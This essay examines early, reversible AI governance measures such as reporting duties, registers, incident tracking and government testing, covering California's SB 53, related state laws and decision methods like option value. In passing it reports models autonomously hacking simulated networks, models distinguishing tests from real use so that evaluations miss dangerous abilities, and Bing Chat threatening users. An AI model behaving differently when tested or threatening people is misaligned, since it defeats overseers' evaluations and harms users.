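# Early, Reversible AI Governance Measures Under Uncertainty About Capabilities

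## Why the timing of AI rules is a problem

Early, reversible governance measures are rules and institutions that a government sets up before it knows how powerful or dangerous a technology will become, and can easily withdraw later. The measures usually proposed for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are duties on companies to report what they build, public registers of models, systems for tracking accidents and misuse, testing by government laboratories, and laws that expire on a fixed date unless legislators renew them. Supporters want the information these measures produce, and would delay heavier restrictions until the evidence is clearer. People disagree about whether this is the right order, and similar disputes about when to regulate a technology predate AI.

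The timing of AI rules is a problem because governments lack the evidence they usually use to write rules. They can consult decades of crash records when setting brake standards for lorries, but for the most capable AI models they have only a few years of records, mostly about models that companies have since replaced.

### What officials do not know

Officials do not know when a given capability will arrive. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, builds simulated corporate networks and lets models try to break into them. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete all 32 steps of one simulated attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. A harder network, Zero Energy, has no deliberately planted way in, and its design went through a security review, according to the institute's *Cyber Testing of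 GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 attempts. The quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

The test conditions favoured the model. The institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The test is therefore weak evidence about what a criminal with an ordinary subscription could do to a real company. It is much stronger evidence that AI capabilities are hard to forecast. Shanklin (2026) wrote in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that the institute had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer", and few officials are better placed to make that prediction.

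The institute had already revised its estimate of how quickly AI models are improving at cybersecurity. It measures the length of task a model can complete reliably, based on the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it cut that estimate to 4.7 months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that newer models have improved faster still. If a law takes two years from first draft to entry into force, the task length would grow eightfold in that time at the first rate and about thirty-four-fold at the second.

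Knowing what a model can do is not enough to predict what harm will follow. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research for governments, with guidance from more than 100 experts. It found many documented cases of scams, fraud and sexual imagery made without consent, but little systematic data on how common or severe such harms are. It could not determine whether AI would help cyberattackers or defenders more. Tests before release can also miss harmful behaviour. In one study the report describes, models tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on standard benchmarks as more reliable models. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Britain's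 National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to reassess their resilience after the Zero Energy result, which is sensible advice but not an estimate of the damage to expect.

Officials know even less about which rules would work. In 2025 twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks, which explain how a developer will assess and manage severe risks. Bengio and colleagues still found only limited evidence that such risk management reduces harm in practice. Rules can also become outdated as the technology changes. Some governments decide which models to regulate by the amount of computing used to train them. Developers have since found large gains in letting a model compute for longer when it answers, and a training threshold does not count that computing. Companies also hold much of the expertise needed to design better rules. Stanford's *Regulating Under Uncertainty* (2024)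 treats this as a central difficulty.

### The Collingridge dilemma

The general form of this problem is called the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge, a British scholar who described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To avoid a technology's bad effects, people must know about them and be able to change the technology. Collingridge argued that these two conditions seldom hold together. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", he wrote in a sentence quoted in Edge's *The Collingridge Dilemma*. By the time the need is apparent, he continued, change has become expensive and slow.

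*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution or the problems with leaded petrol. Later generations could see these effects but found the car very hard to change.

Regulators who act early lack information, while those who act late find it harder to use their powers. A government keeps its legal powers as an industry grows, but other technologies adapt to the established one, so changing it means changing them too. Money already spent adds to the resistance. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) lists the features that Collingridge associated with inflexible technologies such as nuclear power and the US space shuttle: long lead times, large units, heavy capital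 costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. People who profit from a technology also organise to keep it. Regulators then have to deal with products already in wide use. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, uses the car as an example here too, since millions of polluting cars were on the road before anyone began to clean them up.

Collingridge also described a subtler trap, the "hedging circle". Electricity planners feared shortages and built enough capacity to meet high forecasts of demand. Consumers adjusted to the plentiful supply, the forecasts came true, and further expansion looked like the cautious choice. AI companies have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of spending on data centres, betting that computing power will stay important. The same circle may be at work here, but showing that would take evidence about demand for AI.

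Collingridge thought it hopeless to try to solve the dilemma through better prediction, as many responses do. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he held that nobody can fully justify a decision in advance and that error is unavoidable. He therefore favoured decisions that are easy to correct, where "the mistake can be discovered quickly and cheaply" and putting it right costs little. In practice, this meant keeping several technical options open, preferring many small units to a few very large ones, and choosing options with low fixed costs when nobody knows what a remedy would cost. He acknowledged that such flexibility is usually expensive.

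His advice was mainly about choosing technologies. The case for reversible AI rules applies it to laws. Legislators may be able to repeal a statute easily, but that doesn't make the technology it permits easier to recall. Once a company releases an open-weight model, one whose internal parameters anyone can download and run, neither the company nor a government can get it back, even if legislators repeal the law that allowed the release.

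### Where the dilemma is too simple

Croy objected that the advice to take the most correctable path would have been useless to an engineer in 1908, because if nobody could foresee air pollution from cars, nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring for it either. On this view, someone who is completely ignorant has no reason to prefer any path and might as well choose at random. Paying for correctability makes sense only if someone can predict, at least roughly, that the likely mistakes will be serious enough to justify the expense.

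Someone can usually foresee some of a technology's consequences. Knowledge comes by degrees, and in 1990 the consequences of electric cars were far easier to forecast than those of the first cars had been. Croy therefore drew the modest conclusion that some of the options under development should always be correctable. The same reasoning applies to AI rules. Reporting systems and government laboratories cost money, and the case for them depends on some prior belief that there is something worth finding.

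History also gives reason to doubt the most pessimistic view. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews about forty years of experience and finds that industrial democracies controlled many technological risks quite well. They succeeded where a new technology caused harm in a familiar way, as when a new kind of factory emits pollutants that chemists already understand. They also succeeded in civil aviation and, according to the article, nuclear power, where engineers could build layers of precaution into a limited number of closely watched systems. Early research on recombinant DNA went ahead only after a moratorium, a risk assessment and tighter laboratory rules, although by the article's own account the good outcome may have been partly luck.

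Some of the difficult cases involved a newly discovered route to harm, such as the destruction of ozone by chlorofluorocarbons. In others, the risk depended mostly on how people chose to use a versatile tool, or the technology had no clear boundary, so rules covered too much or too little. The article places AI among these weakly defined technologies. That seems right for AI as a whole but too pessimistic for parts of it. Breaking into a network is an old kind of harm with known defences, even when a model does it. Loss of human control over an AI system would be a new kind, with no accident record to learn from.

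A deeper criticism is aimed at the idea of two phases, in which society is at first free to steer a technology but knows too little about it, and is stuck with it by the time it knows more. Genus and Stirling discuss the objection that this separates technology from society too neatly. People work out what a technology is for while they are developing it, and technical and social questions shape each other throughout. There is no distinct early stage at which a neutral government would need only the facts in order to steer.

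Early choices are also political because they already reflect who has money and standing. Collingridge saw part of this, and complained that experts tend to serve the large organisations that commission their work. But Genus and Stirling fault him for never explaining how to identify the people a technology will affect, or how those people could gain real influence over decisions. They are also uneasy with the word "control" and would put more weight on democratic accountability. They concede that a method of small, correctable steps is hard to reconcile with problems that need urgent, large-scale change, which matters to anyone who thinks AI is such a problem.

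AI supports the critics' argument, because people came to depend on it while its risks were still poorly understood. By February 2026, almost a billion people were using general-purpose AI, and applications in healthcare, finance and education relied on a small number of models. The evidence for several of the most serious risks still came from laboratory studies and theory. Even "early" rules for AI therefore apply to an industry that already has customers, investors and lobbyists.

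### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues call the AI version of the problem the "evidence dilemma". Capabilities improve rapidly, while evidence about risks and remedies emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to those risks.

AI rules are slow to arrive for several reasons. Researchers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, and models increasingly distinguish a test from real use, so a test can miss a dangerous ability. Developers keep much about their training data and internal evaluations private, sometimes for good commercial or security reasons, and have more capable models in-house than any the public can use. A company that delays a release for further testing may lose customers to a less careful rival. Major legislation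 typically takes years, while the best systems improve significantly from month to month.

Collingridge worried that the technology would become hard to change. The evidence dilemma overlaps with his argument but adds the worry that the rule will also become hard to change, and that a clumsy early law will remain in force after the reasons for it are gone. Making rules reversible directly addresses the worry about rules but only partly addresses the worry about technology.

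The two dilemmas also differ in whether the evidence ever catches up. In Collingridge's example, the effects of the car did become plain. With AI, researchers may finish studying one generation of models after companies have released the next. Bengio and colleagues do not claim that this lag is permanent, but it would be if capabilities kept rising faster than anyone could measure their effects. Their own work illustrates the lag. It drew on evidence published before December 2025 and described agents that could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a human programmer about half an hour. The UK institute published the Zero Energy results a year after that cut-off.

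If progress stalled, evidence would have time to accumulate and the problem would look more like Collingridge's again. Xavier (2026) reports in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has drawn up scenarios for 2030 ranging from a plateau to faster progress, and finds the evidence insufficient to rule any of them out. Xavier concludes from this that governments should review their rules on a fixed cycle and agree in advance on conditions for tightening them. This design is reasonable, but Xavier has not tested it.

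A lasting lag in the evidence would be a problem for more than one approach. Waiting for evidence before making rules works only if the evidence arrives. Starting with light rules and tightening them once the danger is clear has the same weakness, unless someone decides beforehand how clear the danger must be.

### Disclosure, process and limits

How much a government must know before it acts depends on the kind of rule it is considering. A disclosure duty requires a company to share information, such as by publishing its safety framework or reporting a serious incident to a regulator. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, relies largely on duties of this kind. A process duty requires a company to follow a procedure, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities or having a team attack it to find weaknesses, but doesn't specify what the result must be. According to Stanford, the European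 Union's AI Act includes process duties for general-purpose models that pose what it calls systemic risk, along with a duty to report incidents. A binding limit forbids building, using or releasing a model, or allows it only under certain conditions. The AI Act also sets limits by banning uses that carry "unacceptable" risk.

Officials need little more than a workable definition of an incident to require incident reports. They need to know more to require testing. They must know which abilities to test and trust that the tests measure them, which is hard when models can recognise an evaluation. To set a limit, they must say where unacceptable danger begins. If they get it wrong, they will either block useful work or allow the harm they meant to prevent.

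The harm from a mistake tends to rise in the same order, but there are exceptions. A badly drafted reporting duty can be expensive, and a limit does little harm if no company wanted to cross it. The categories also overlap. A duty to test becomes a limit if a regulator may block the release of a model that fails, and a duty to publish a safety framework has more force if the law also requires the company to follow it.

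Supporters of early, reversible measures would impose disclosure and some process duties now, and postpone most binding limits until the evidence is clearer. Those who would wait think governments know too little to write even light AI-specific rules well, and would rely on existing law until particular harms appear. Advocates of binding limits now reply that the worst harms may be irreversible and may occur before there is proof of the danger, so governments must restrict the most dangerous development in advance.

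## The case for early, reversible measures

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) base a strategy on the claim that some steps would make AI safer without slowing its development much, and that governments could take all of them now. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for the time being, while acquiring the staff, information and legal powers they would need to regulate well later. Both work at the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation that advises policymakers.

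### Radical optionality

The argument starts from four assumptions. First, there is a real possibility that "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, will arrive within ten years. Second, nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what good or harm will follow, or how best to govern them. Third, a technology that powerful, with both military and civilian uses, will inevitably need some government oversight. Fourth, capable institutions take years to build, so a government that waits for transformative AI to appear will start too late.

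In a preview draft, Winter and Bullock listed a fifth assumption, that the benefits of transformative AI will probably outweigh its risks. The published essay omits it, which makes the argument easier for pessimists to accept. But the essay is still somewhat optimistic, since it rejects a strict precautionary approach partly on the ground that new technologies have usually benefited society in the long run. Someone who expects AI to be an exception could accept the four remaining assumptions and still want binding limits now. Winter and Bullock reply that such a person should support their measures anyway because, unlike a ban, these measures can pass in the near future.

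If oversight is coming and takes years to prepare, governments should begin preparing. If nobody knows what form AI will take, the preparations should be useful in many different futures. This uncertainty counts against detailed rules, which depend on forecasts. Winter and Bullock give the example of the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, a US law on home taping that personal computers soon made mostly obsolete. They also reject leaving everything to the market. They point out that few people would let private buyers acquire nuclear weapons freely, and that a government caught unprepared by a comparable technology may regulate harshly and badly.

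They apply the same reasoning to preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. If it blocked state AI laws before agreeing on a federal replacement, it would probably take a long time to either pass one or lift the block.

The strategy depends on Winter and Bullock's claim that their measures "would impose only negligible burdens on AI companies" and that taxpayers would bear the real expense. In a passage quoted by Import AI, a newsletter whose author works at Anthropic, they call the strategy radical because it would have governments spend "an extraordinary amount of money, effort, and political capital" on it. They argue that even a measure with a 95% chance of achieving nothing would be worth paying for, given what is at stake.

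That last argument would justify almost any spending with a small chance of helping, so a government cannot use it to decide what to fund first. Political capital is also scarcer than money. A minister who uses it up on a testing laboratory may have none left to pass the law that the laboratory's findings show is needed.

The claim about companies has better support. Under President Biden, the US Bureau of Industry and Security proposed that developers of the most advanced models report the results of their internal safety tests and how they protect model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Winter and Bullock estimate that about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months. That estimate leaves out the larger tasks of running the tests, keeping records and having lawyers check the email, but the leading companies ran such tests anyway. None of the affected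 companies objected to the basic idea during the public consultation, although OpenAI and Anthropic asked for changes to the content and frequency of the reports and stressed secure handling. The government abandoned the proposal after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

### Evidence-seeking policy

Winter and Bullock treat ignorance as a reason to prepare. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, add that the ignorance results partly from having no rules. Several politicians, investors and academics had called for "evidence-based" AI policy, by which they usually meant that governments should not commit to strong measures without strong proof. Casper and his co-authors accept that evidence is indispensable, but they object to applying the same high standard to rules whose purpose is to produce evidence.

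Much of the relevant evidence is inside companies, which choose what to release. In February 2023 Microsoft launched Bing Chat, a browsing assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Companies may also avoid writing dangers down. A guide for corporate staff quoted in the paper warns that an engineer's email about a design flaw can later help an opposing lawyer win over a jury. A government that requires disclosure only after it has proof of danger could therefore wait a very long time for that proof.

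The paper separates "substantive" regulation, roughly the binding limits described earlier, from "process" regulation, which here includes duties to disclose as well as to test. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a nutrition label requirement is a process rule. Poor scientific understanding can be a fair reason to postpone substantive rules, but Casper and colleagues argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner.

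They propose 15 goals. One is a government institute that studies risks and tests systems. Nine concern documentation. Developers would register their most advanced models and describe the models' basic features and intended uses. They would record the results of internal and independent risk assessments, their plans for reducing risk, and what they learn by monitoring a model after release. They would also document their security, use of computing power, and procedures for shutting a system down.

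Two more goals are meant to stop this paperwork from becoming a formality. Developers would publish redacted versions and give officials the full text, and courts could compare a defendant's documents with those of its competitors. A company that took fewer precautions than its rivals would then have reason to fear a lawsuit. The remaining three goals are labelling AI-generated content, protecting whistleblowers and reporting incidents. By the paper's count in February 2025, the European Union fully met nine of the 15 goals and the United States met one, by having an institute. None of the seven jurisdictions it reviewed had given courts the power to compare documents.

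These goals share a label, but some require much more work than others. Registering a model requires filling in a form, while an independent risk assessment requires outside experts with access to a system the company may not have released. Casper and colleagues answer that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already publicly committed to the most burdensome practices. This is a good answer for those three companies, but it is weaker for a new competitor. Because of these commitments, officials would also initially learn little from some of the duties that they could not already read.

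Opponents fear that information gathered this way will lead to heavier regulation. Casper and colleagues accept that it might, but say this would happen only because the evidence had persuaded people, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work. They are less convincing when they compare today's calls for proof with the delaying tactics of tobacco and fossil fuel companies. Those cases show that an industry can abuse demands for evidence, but not that any particular person who demands evidence about AI is wrong.

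### "Trust but verify"

One of the articles they criticised, led by Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University with sixteen co-authors, argued that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policy. Yet Bommasani was later a lead writer of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which shares much of the critics' outlook. Governor Gavin Newsom requested the report in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier AI safety bill, and it was published in June 2025. It recommends "evidence-generating policy" and counts simulations, modelling and historical cases as evidence, along with harms already observed. The two camps disagreed mostly about strong measures, which neither was proposing to adopt immediately.

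The report calls its approach "trust but verify". Companies know most about their own systems but publish selectively, so the report proposes drawing on their expertise, requiring them to publish information to a clear standard, and giving other people ways to check it. Whistleblower protections would let employees contradict their employer, and legal safe harbours would let outside researchers test models without fear of being sued. Even a perfectly designed safety policy would miss some harms, so the state would also collect reports of what goes wrong after release.

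Bommasani and colleagues argue from the history of the internet that initial design decisions shape a technology for decades. They want legislators to be able to replace a threshold altogether if what it measures stops mattering, though they do not endorse any particular bill.

Some people who are usually wary of regulation also support this approach. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market American Enterprise Institute, calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Verification is harder than transparency, but unless a qualified outsider examines a company's published safety framework, the public has little more than the company's word.

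### The instruments and their costs

The table lists six instruments that supporters of early action commonly propose. Its last column describes the legal or practical step that would end each one.

| Instrument | What it requires | What it should reveal | What it costs | How a government undoes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty | Developers send officials test results, risk assessments or security details | Dangers that developers have found, and their response | Staff time and legal review; secure storage and expert readers in government | Repeal the duty or withdraw the agency rule |
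| Register | Developers enter each model, or themselves, above a set threshold | Who is building advanced models | A short filing; some unnecessary paperwork if the threshold is badly drawn | Close the register |
| Incident tracking | Developers report specified accidents and misuse by a deadline | Harms that tests before release missed | Monitoring by companies; officials to sort and investigate reports | End the duty; old reports remain usable |
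| Whistleblower protection | Employers may not punish staff who report serious risks | Problems that managers have kept quiet | Some frivolous lawsuits; some risk to trade secrets | Repeal it for future disclosures |
| Government testing | Officials get access to models and run their own tests | What a model can do, measured by someone who isn't selling it | Salaries and computing, mostly at public expense | Cut the budget |
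| Sunset clause | Legislators vote again by a fixed date if they want to keep a law | Whether the law was worth keeping, provided someone reviews it | Legislators' time; uncertainty for companies | Let the law lapse |

Winter and Bullock want both a duty to publish and a duty to report confidentially. Academics and campaigners can examine a public document, but it may expose trade secrets. A confidential report can contain much more, though only officials will read it. Winter and Bullock would leave confidential reporting to the federal government because most states lack the staff to handle it securely.

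A register is the least expensive of these measures, but it also gives governments the least information. It is mainly useful as a foundation for other rules, because an agency can't inspect or warn a developer it doesn't know about. Hadfield (2026), a professor at Johns Hopkins University, describes registration of frontier models as legal infrastructure, which helps governments write and apply rules they have not yet decided on.

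Whistleblower protection is of little use unless it covers reports of lawful conduct. In a field with few rules, a company could release a dangerous model without breaking any. Winter and Bullock therefore favour a federal bill from Senator Chuck Grassley that would protect employees who report "substantial and specific" public dangers even if nobody has broken the law.

Most of the public money would go to government testing. Winter and Bullock write that Britain gives its AI Security Institute roughly ten times the funding of the US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and they think even Britain spends far too little. Testing is also an example of how loosely people use "reversible". A finance ministry can close a laboratory in a single budget, but the experts will find other jobs and a later government may need years to replace them. Under Winter and Bullock's fourth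 assumption, closing the laboratory during a quiet period would be a serious mistake.

Once reporting works, Winter and Bullock would add independent audits to check whether a company's safety policies are adequate and whether the company follows them. They concede that audits are "not quite as light-touch" as reports.

Neither their list nor that of Casper and colleagues includes sunset clauses. Yet Winter and Bullock warn that regulatory systems are harder to change than people expect, and an expiry date is, at least on paper, the most direct remedy. But it also makes building expertise harder, because a law that may lapse in three years is a poor basis for hiring.

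### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025 and combines several of these instruments. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. The law covers "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun to train a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, counting those used for later fine-tuning. Its heavier duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

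The law addresses "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also provide expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's or user's control. The law does not cover discrimination, fraud by human users or most everyday harms.

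Every frontier developer has three main duties:

- By the time it releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish a transparency report giving the release date, supported languages, intended uses and any general restrictions on use.
- It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, although the law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith.
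- It must report a "critical safety incident", a narrow category centred on death, injury and loss of control, to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

A large developer must also write, publish and follow a safety framework. In it, the company must explain, among other things, how it decides that a model's abilities have become dangerous, how it responds, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects model weights from theft. The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change. In its transparency reports, it must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and describe how far outside evaluators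 took part.

Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. Officials could learn something new from these summaries, because companies often use their most capable models in-house before anyone outside can examine them. The public won't see the summaries, because they are exempt from California's public records law, as are incident reports and whistleblowers' reports. From January 2027, however, the office must publish an anonymised annual account of the incidents it has reviewed.

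The maximum civil penalty is $1 million, according to the legislative tracking service BillTrack50 (2025). For a large developer, that is less than 0.2% of annual revenue. Winter and Bullock note that the new whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing catastrophic risk, so an engineer on another team who discovered a danger would have to rely on older, more general laws.

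Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) identifies a larger gap. A company that discovers a substantial catastrophic risk in a model already in use has no duty under SB 53 to reduce it. The law does require a large developer to follow its own framework, and the developer can face a penalty for skipping a precaution it promised there, but it decides which precautions to promise.

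SB 53 is fairly easy to reverse. Repealing it would end its duties, and companies could return to voluntary disclosure. The Office of Emergency Services may also let developers satisfy the incident-reporting rules by meeting an equivalent federal standard, and must withdraw that permission if the standard no longer qualifies.

Updating the law will be harder. The thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million are in the statute, so only legislators can change them, although the Department of Technology must recommend changes every year from January 2027. Winter and Bullock cite SB 1047 as a warning. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, and within months the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent under $6 million on the final training run for the base of a leading model. They would let an agency set such definitions, which SB 53 does not allow.

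### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to disclose an incident, compared with California's 15 days, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules, so New York has less need for new legislation when the technology changes. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026). Large developers must also file details of their business with the office or pay $1,000 a day, which gives the state a basic register of companies.

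Illinois went furthest on verification. Its law, signed on 6 July 2026, is the first in any state to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditors will check whether companies comply with their own frameworks (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Show Your Work*, 2026). The audits should catch a company that ignores its framework, but not one whose framework demands very little. The law takes effect in January 2027, and the framework and audit duties begin a year later.

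Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as a de facto national standard, while Levi and colleagues see an emerging patchwork. Both descriptions fit, since the central duties are much the same but the deadlines, audits and penalties differ. All three states also allow developers to meet certain duties by complying with equivalent federal standards, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). Congress could therefore take over some of this regulation without the states first having to repeal their laws.

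### When to use the option

Supporters do not present these laws as sufficient. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, calls SB 53 a "critical first step" and says it should not be the "final chapter" in US AI policy. The report argues that California will still need better ways to evaluate models and a response to the possibility that AI will automate AI research.

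Building a government's capacity to regulate may make it more eager to regulate. Winter and Bullock take this objection seriously, but answer that reporting duties and testing programmes are not "weighty substantive authorities" and that elected politicians can supervise the agencies involved. Import AI supports all their recommendations but doubts this reply, because a determined government can use a modest power much more forcefully than its drafters imagined.

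Winter and Bullock fear abuse, so they do not recommend a large expansion of emergency powers. They point to the US Department of War's dispute with Anthropic, in which the government appeared to use powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime against a domestic company over a contract. Their caution is reasonable, but a government that followed their advice might recognise an emergency sooner than it does now and still lack the legal power to stop it.

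They also leave open when a government should move from preparing to regulating. In a shorter statement of the case, Bullock (2026) says he cannot promise that everyone will agree on when AI has become advanced enough to make regulation a national security imperative. He recommends "if-then" rules, which take effect once a specified condition occurs, but proposes no condition. Winter and Bullock write that substantive regulation could become necessary if transformative AI is imminent and "dire risks to public safety are manifesting", but they do not explain how officials would recognise either condition.

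## How planners decide when the future is uncertain

Since at least the 1970s, economists and engineers have studied when to commit and when to wait, mostly in decisions about wild land, reservoirs and flood walls. Their methods help a planner decide what to do now and what to leave until more is known. Each method works only under certain conditions, and AI does not clearly meet them.

### Option value

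The first method began as an argument about conservation. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and a separate article that year by the economist Claude Henry argued that delaying an irreversible decision has a value of its own when more information is expected.

*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) gives the simplest version. A landowner can build on wild land now, or leave it alone and decide again later. Building is permanent. Nobody yet knows whether the land will be worth more wild or built on, but that will be clear by the time of the later decision.

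For example, suppose a building would be worth 60 in the second period, while the wild land will turn out to be worth either 100 or nothing, with equal chances. The wild land is worth 50 on average, so an owner who looks only at averages plans to build and expects 60. An owner who waits to find out will keep the land wild if it proves to be worth 100 and build on it otherwise, which gives an average of 80. The difference of 20 is the option value. Building now makes sense only if it brings in at least 20 more during the first period than leaving the land wild.

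In general, the option value is

E[max(built, wild)] − max(E[built], E[wild])

where "built" and "wild" are the second-period benefits of each use and E is the average over everything that might happen. The first term lets the owner learn the facts and then choose. In the second the owner chooses on the averages alone. The first term can never be the smaller one, so option value is never negative. Fisher notes that this result does not depend on disliking risk. Even an owner who is indifferent to risk should pay something for flexibility.

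In this model, waiting is valuable only because the owner learns something in the meantime and can still act on it. The model also assumes that the information arrives by itself. Casper and colleagues' main point was that evidence about AI often doesn't, because it stays inside companies. A reporting duty is a way to get that evidence, but it takes effort that the landowner in the model doesn't need to make.

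Option value gives a reason to delay whichever step is irreversible, but people disagree about whether that step is, for example, releasing an open-weight model or passing a new law. The OECD points out that the costs of a policy can be irreversible too, as when a business has to buy equipment with only one use. Both sides of the argument over AI limits can therefore appeal to option value, and it won't settle the argument until they agree on what could be undone and how much would be lost in undoing it.

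Companies also hold options. Fisher shows that the landowner's formula is equivalent to one the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck use for a firm deciding whether to build a factory now or wait for news about prices. A developer that expects the rules to change next year has the same reason to put off an investment it can't reverse. So a government that keeps its own options open imposes some cost on the companies it may later regulate, even if it never regulates them. Winter and Bullock leave this cost out when they estimate that the burdens are negligible.

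### Regret

An option value calculation needs probabilities, and many people doubt that anyone can give a meaningful probability for an AI catastrophe. Minimax regret is a decision rule that doesn't need them. Regret is how much worse the planner's choice turns out than the best choice in hindsight. The planner works out the largest possible regret for each option and picks the option with the smallest one.

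The obvious objection is that the rule treats remote dangers like likely ones. A homeowner who followed it would pay the same for flood insurance whether the chance of a flood was one in ten or one in ten million, because the regret after an uninsured flood is the same. For AI, the rule's recommendation therefore depends heavily on which disasters the planner considers.

Planners also use the word "regret" more loosely. A no-regret measure is worthwhile in every future they consider. Few measures meet that standard, so planners often speak of low-regret measures instead. Raising an existing flood wall, for example, reduces risk immediately under almost any forecast, but the money could have gone to something else. Reporting duties for AI are also low-regret rather than no-regret, because lawyers and officials will have spent time on them even if no danger ever appears.

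### From robust plans to pathways

Robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and colleagues developed, is another way to choose policies when probabilities are missing. Analysts use many computer runs to generate a large set of possible futures and test each candidate policy against all of them. They look for a policy that does acceptably well across the set, even if another policy would do better in the future that seems most likely.

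A robust plan can still fail if planners fix everything at the start and the future turns out to be unlike any they tested. In *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013) observe that officials learn and change course as events unfold, but they usually improvise these changes. The paper proposes working them out in advance and names Collingridge as one of the forerunners of this idea.

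Their method begins with a measurable definition of success, such as a maximum frequency of water shortages. Analysts examine a range of possible futures to see where current policy would miss that target. They then list possible actions and find the "tipping point" of each, the conditions under which it no longer meets the target. The date when those conditions arrive is the action's "sell-by date", and it differs from one future to another. A rough estimate of this date is enough, for example that an action will last about 50 years, and in any case between 40 and 60.

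The analysts next link actions into pathways and draw them like a metro map, with transfer stations where one action stops working and another can take over. In one example from the paper, current policy begins to miss its targets after four years. Actions A and D would each work for the rest of the century in every future. Action B would fail about five years after its adoption, so the money spent on it might be wasted. Action C would last in every future except one. Choosing it is risky, but the planner knows beforehand which future would make it fail and what to switch to.

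Finally, the planners choose the information they will track, called "signposts", and the values at which they will act, called "triggers". A trigger may lead to a small correction, or to a complete rethink of the plan if its assumptions no longer hold.

It is hard to show that these planning methods work better than the alternatives. Haasnoot and colleagues quote an earlier paper's remark that nothing done in the short term can "prove" a planning method, and that watching one plan over time doesn't help much without a rival plan to compare it with. Their own trial, which they call a first tentative test, was a simplified study of a Dutch lake that stores fresh water. It suggested that existing policy would suffice for about 30 years and that modest improvements could add another ten.

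### The Thames Estuary plan

London has used a plan of this kind since 2012, when the Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, published Thames Estuary 2100. The area's defences include 330 kilometres of walls and embankments and the Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates that the agency closes against storm tides. Together they protect 1.42 million people.

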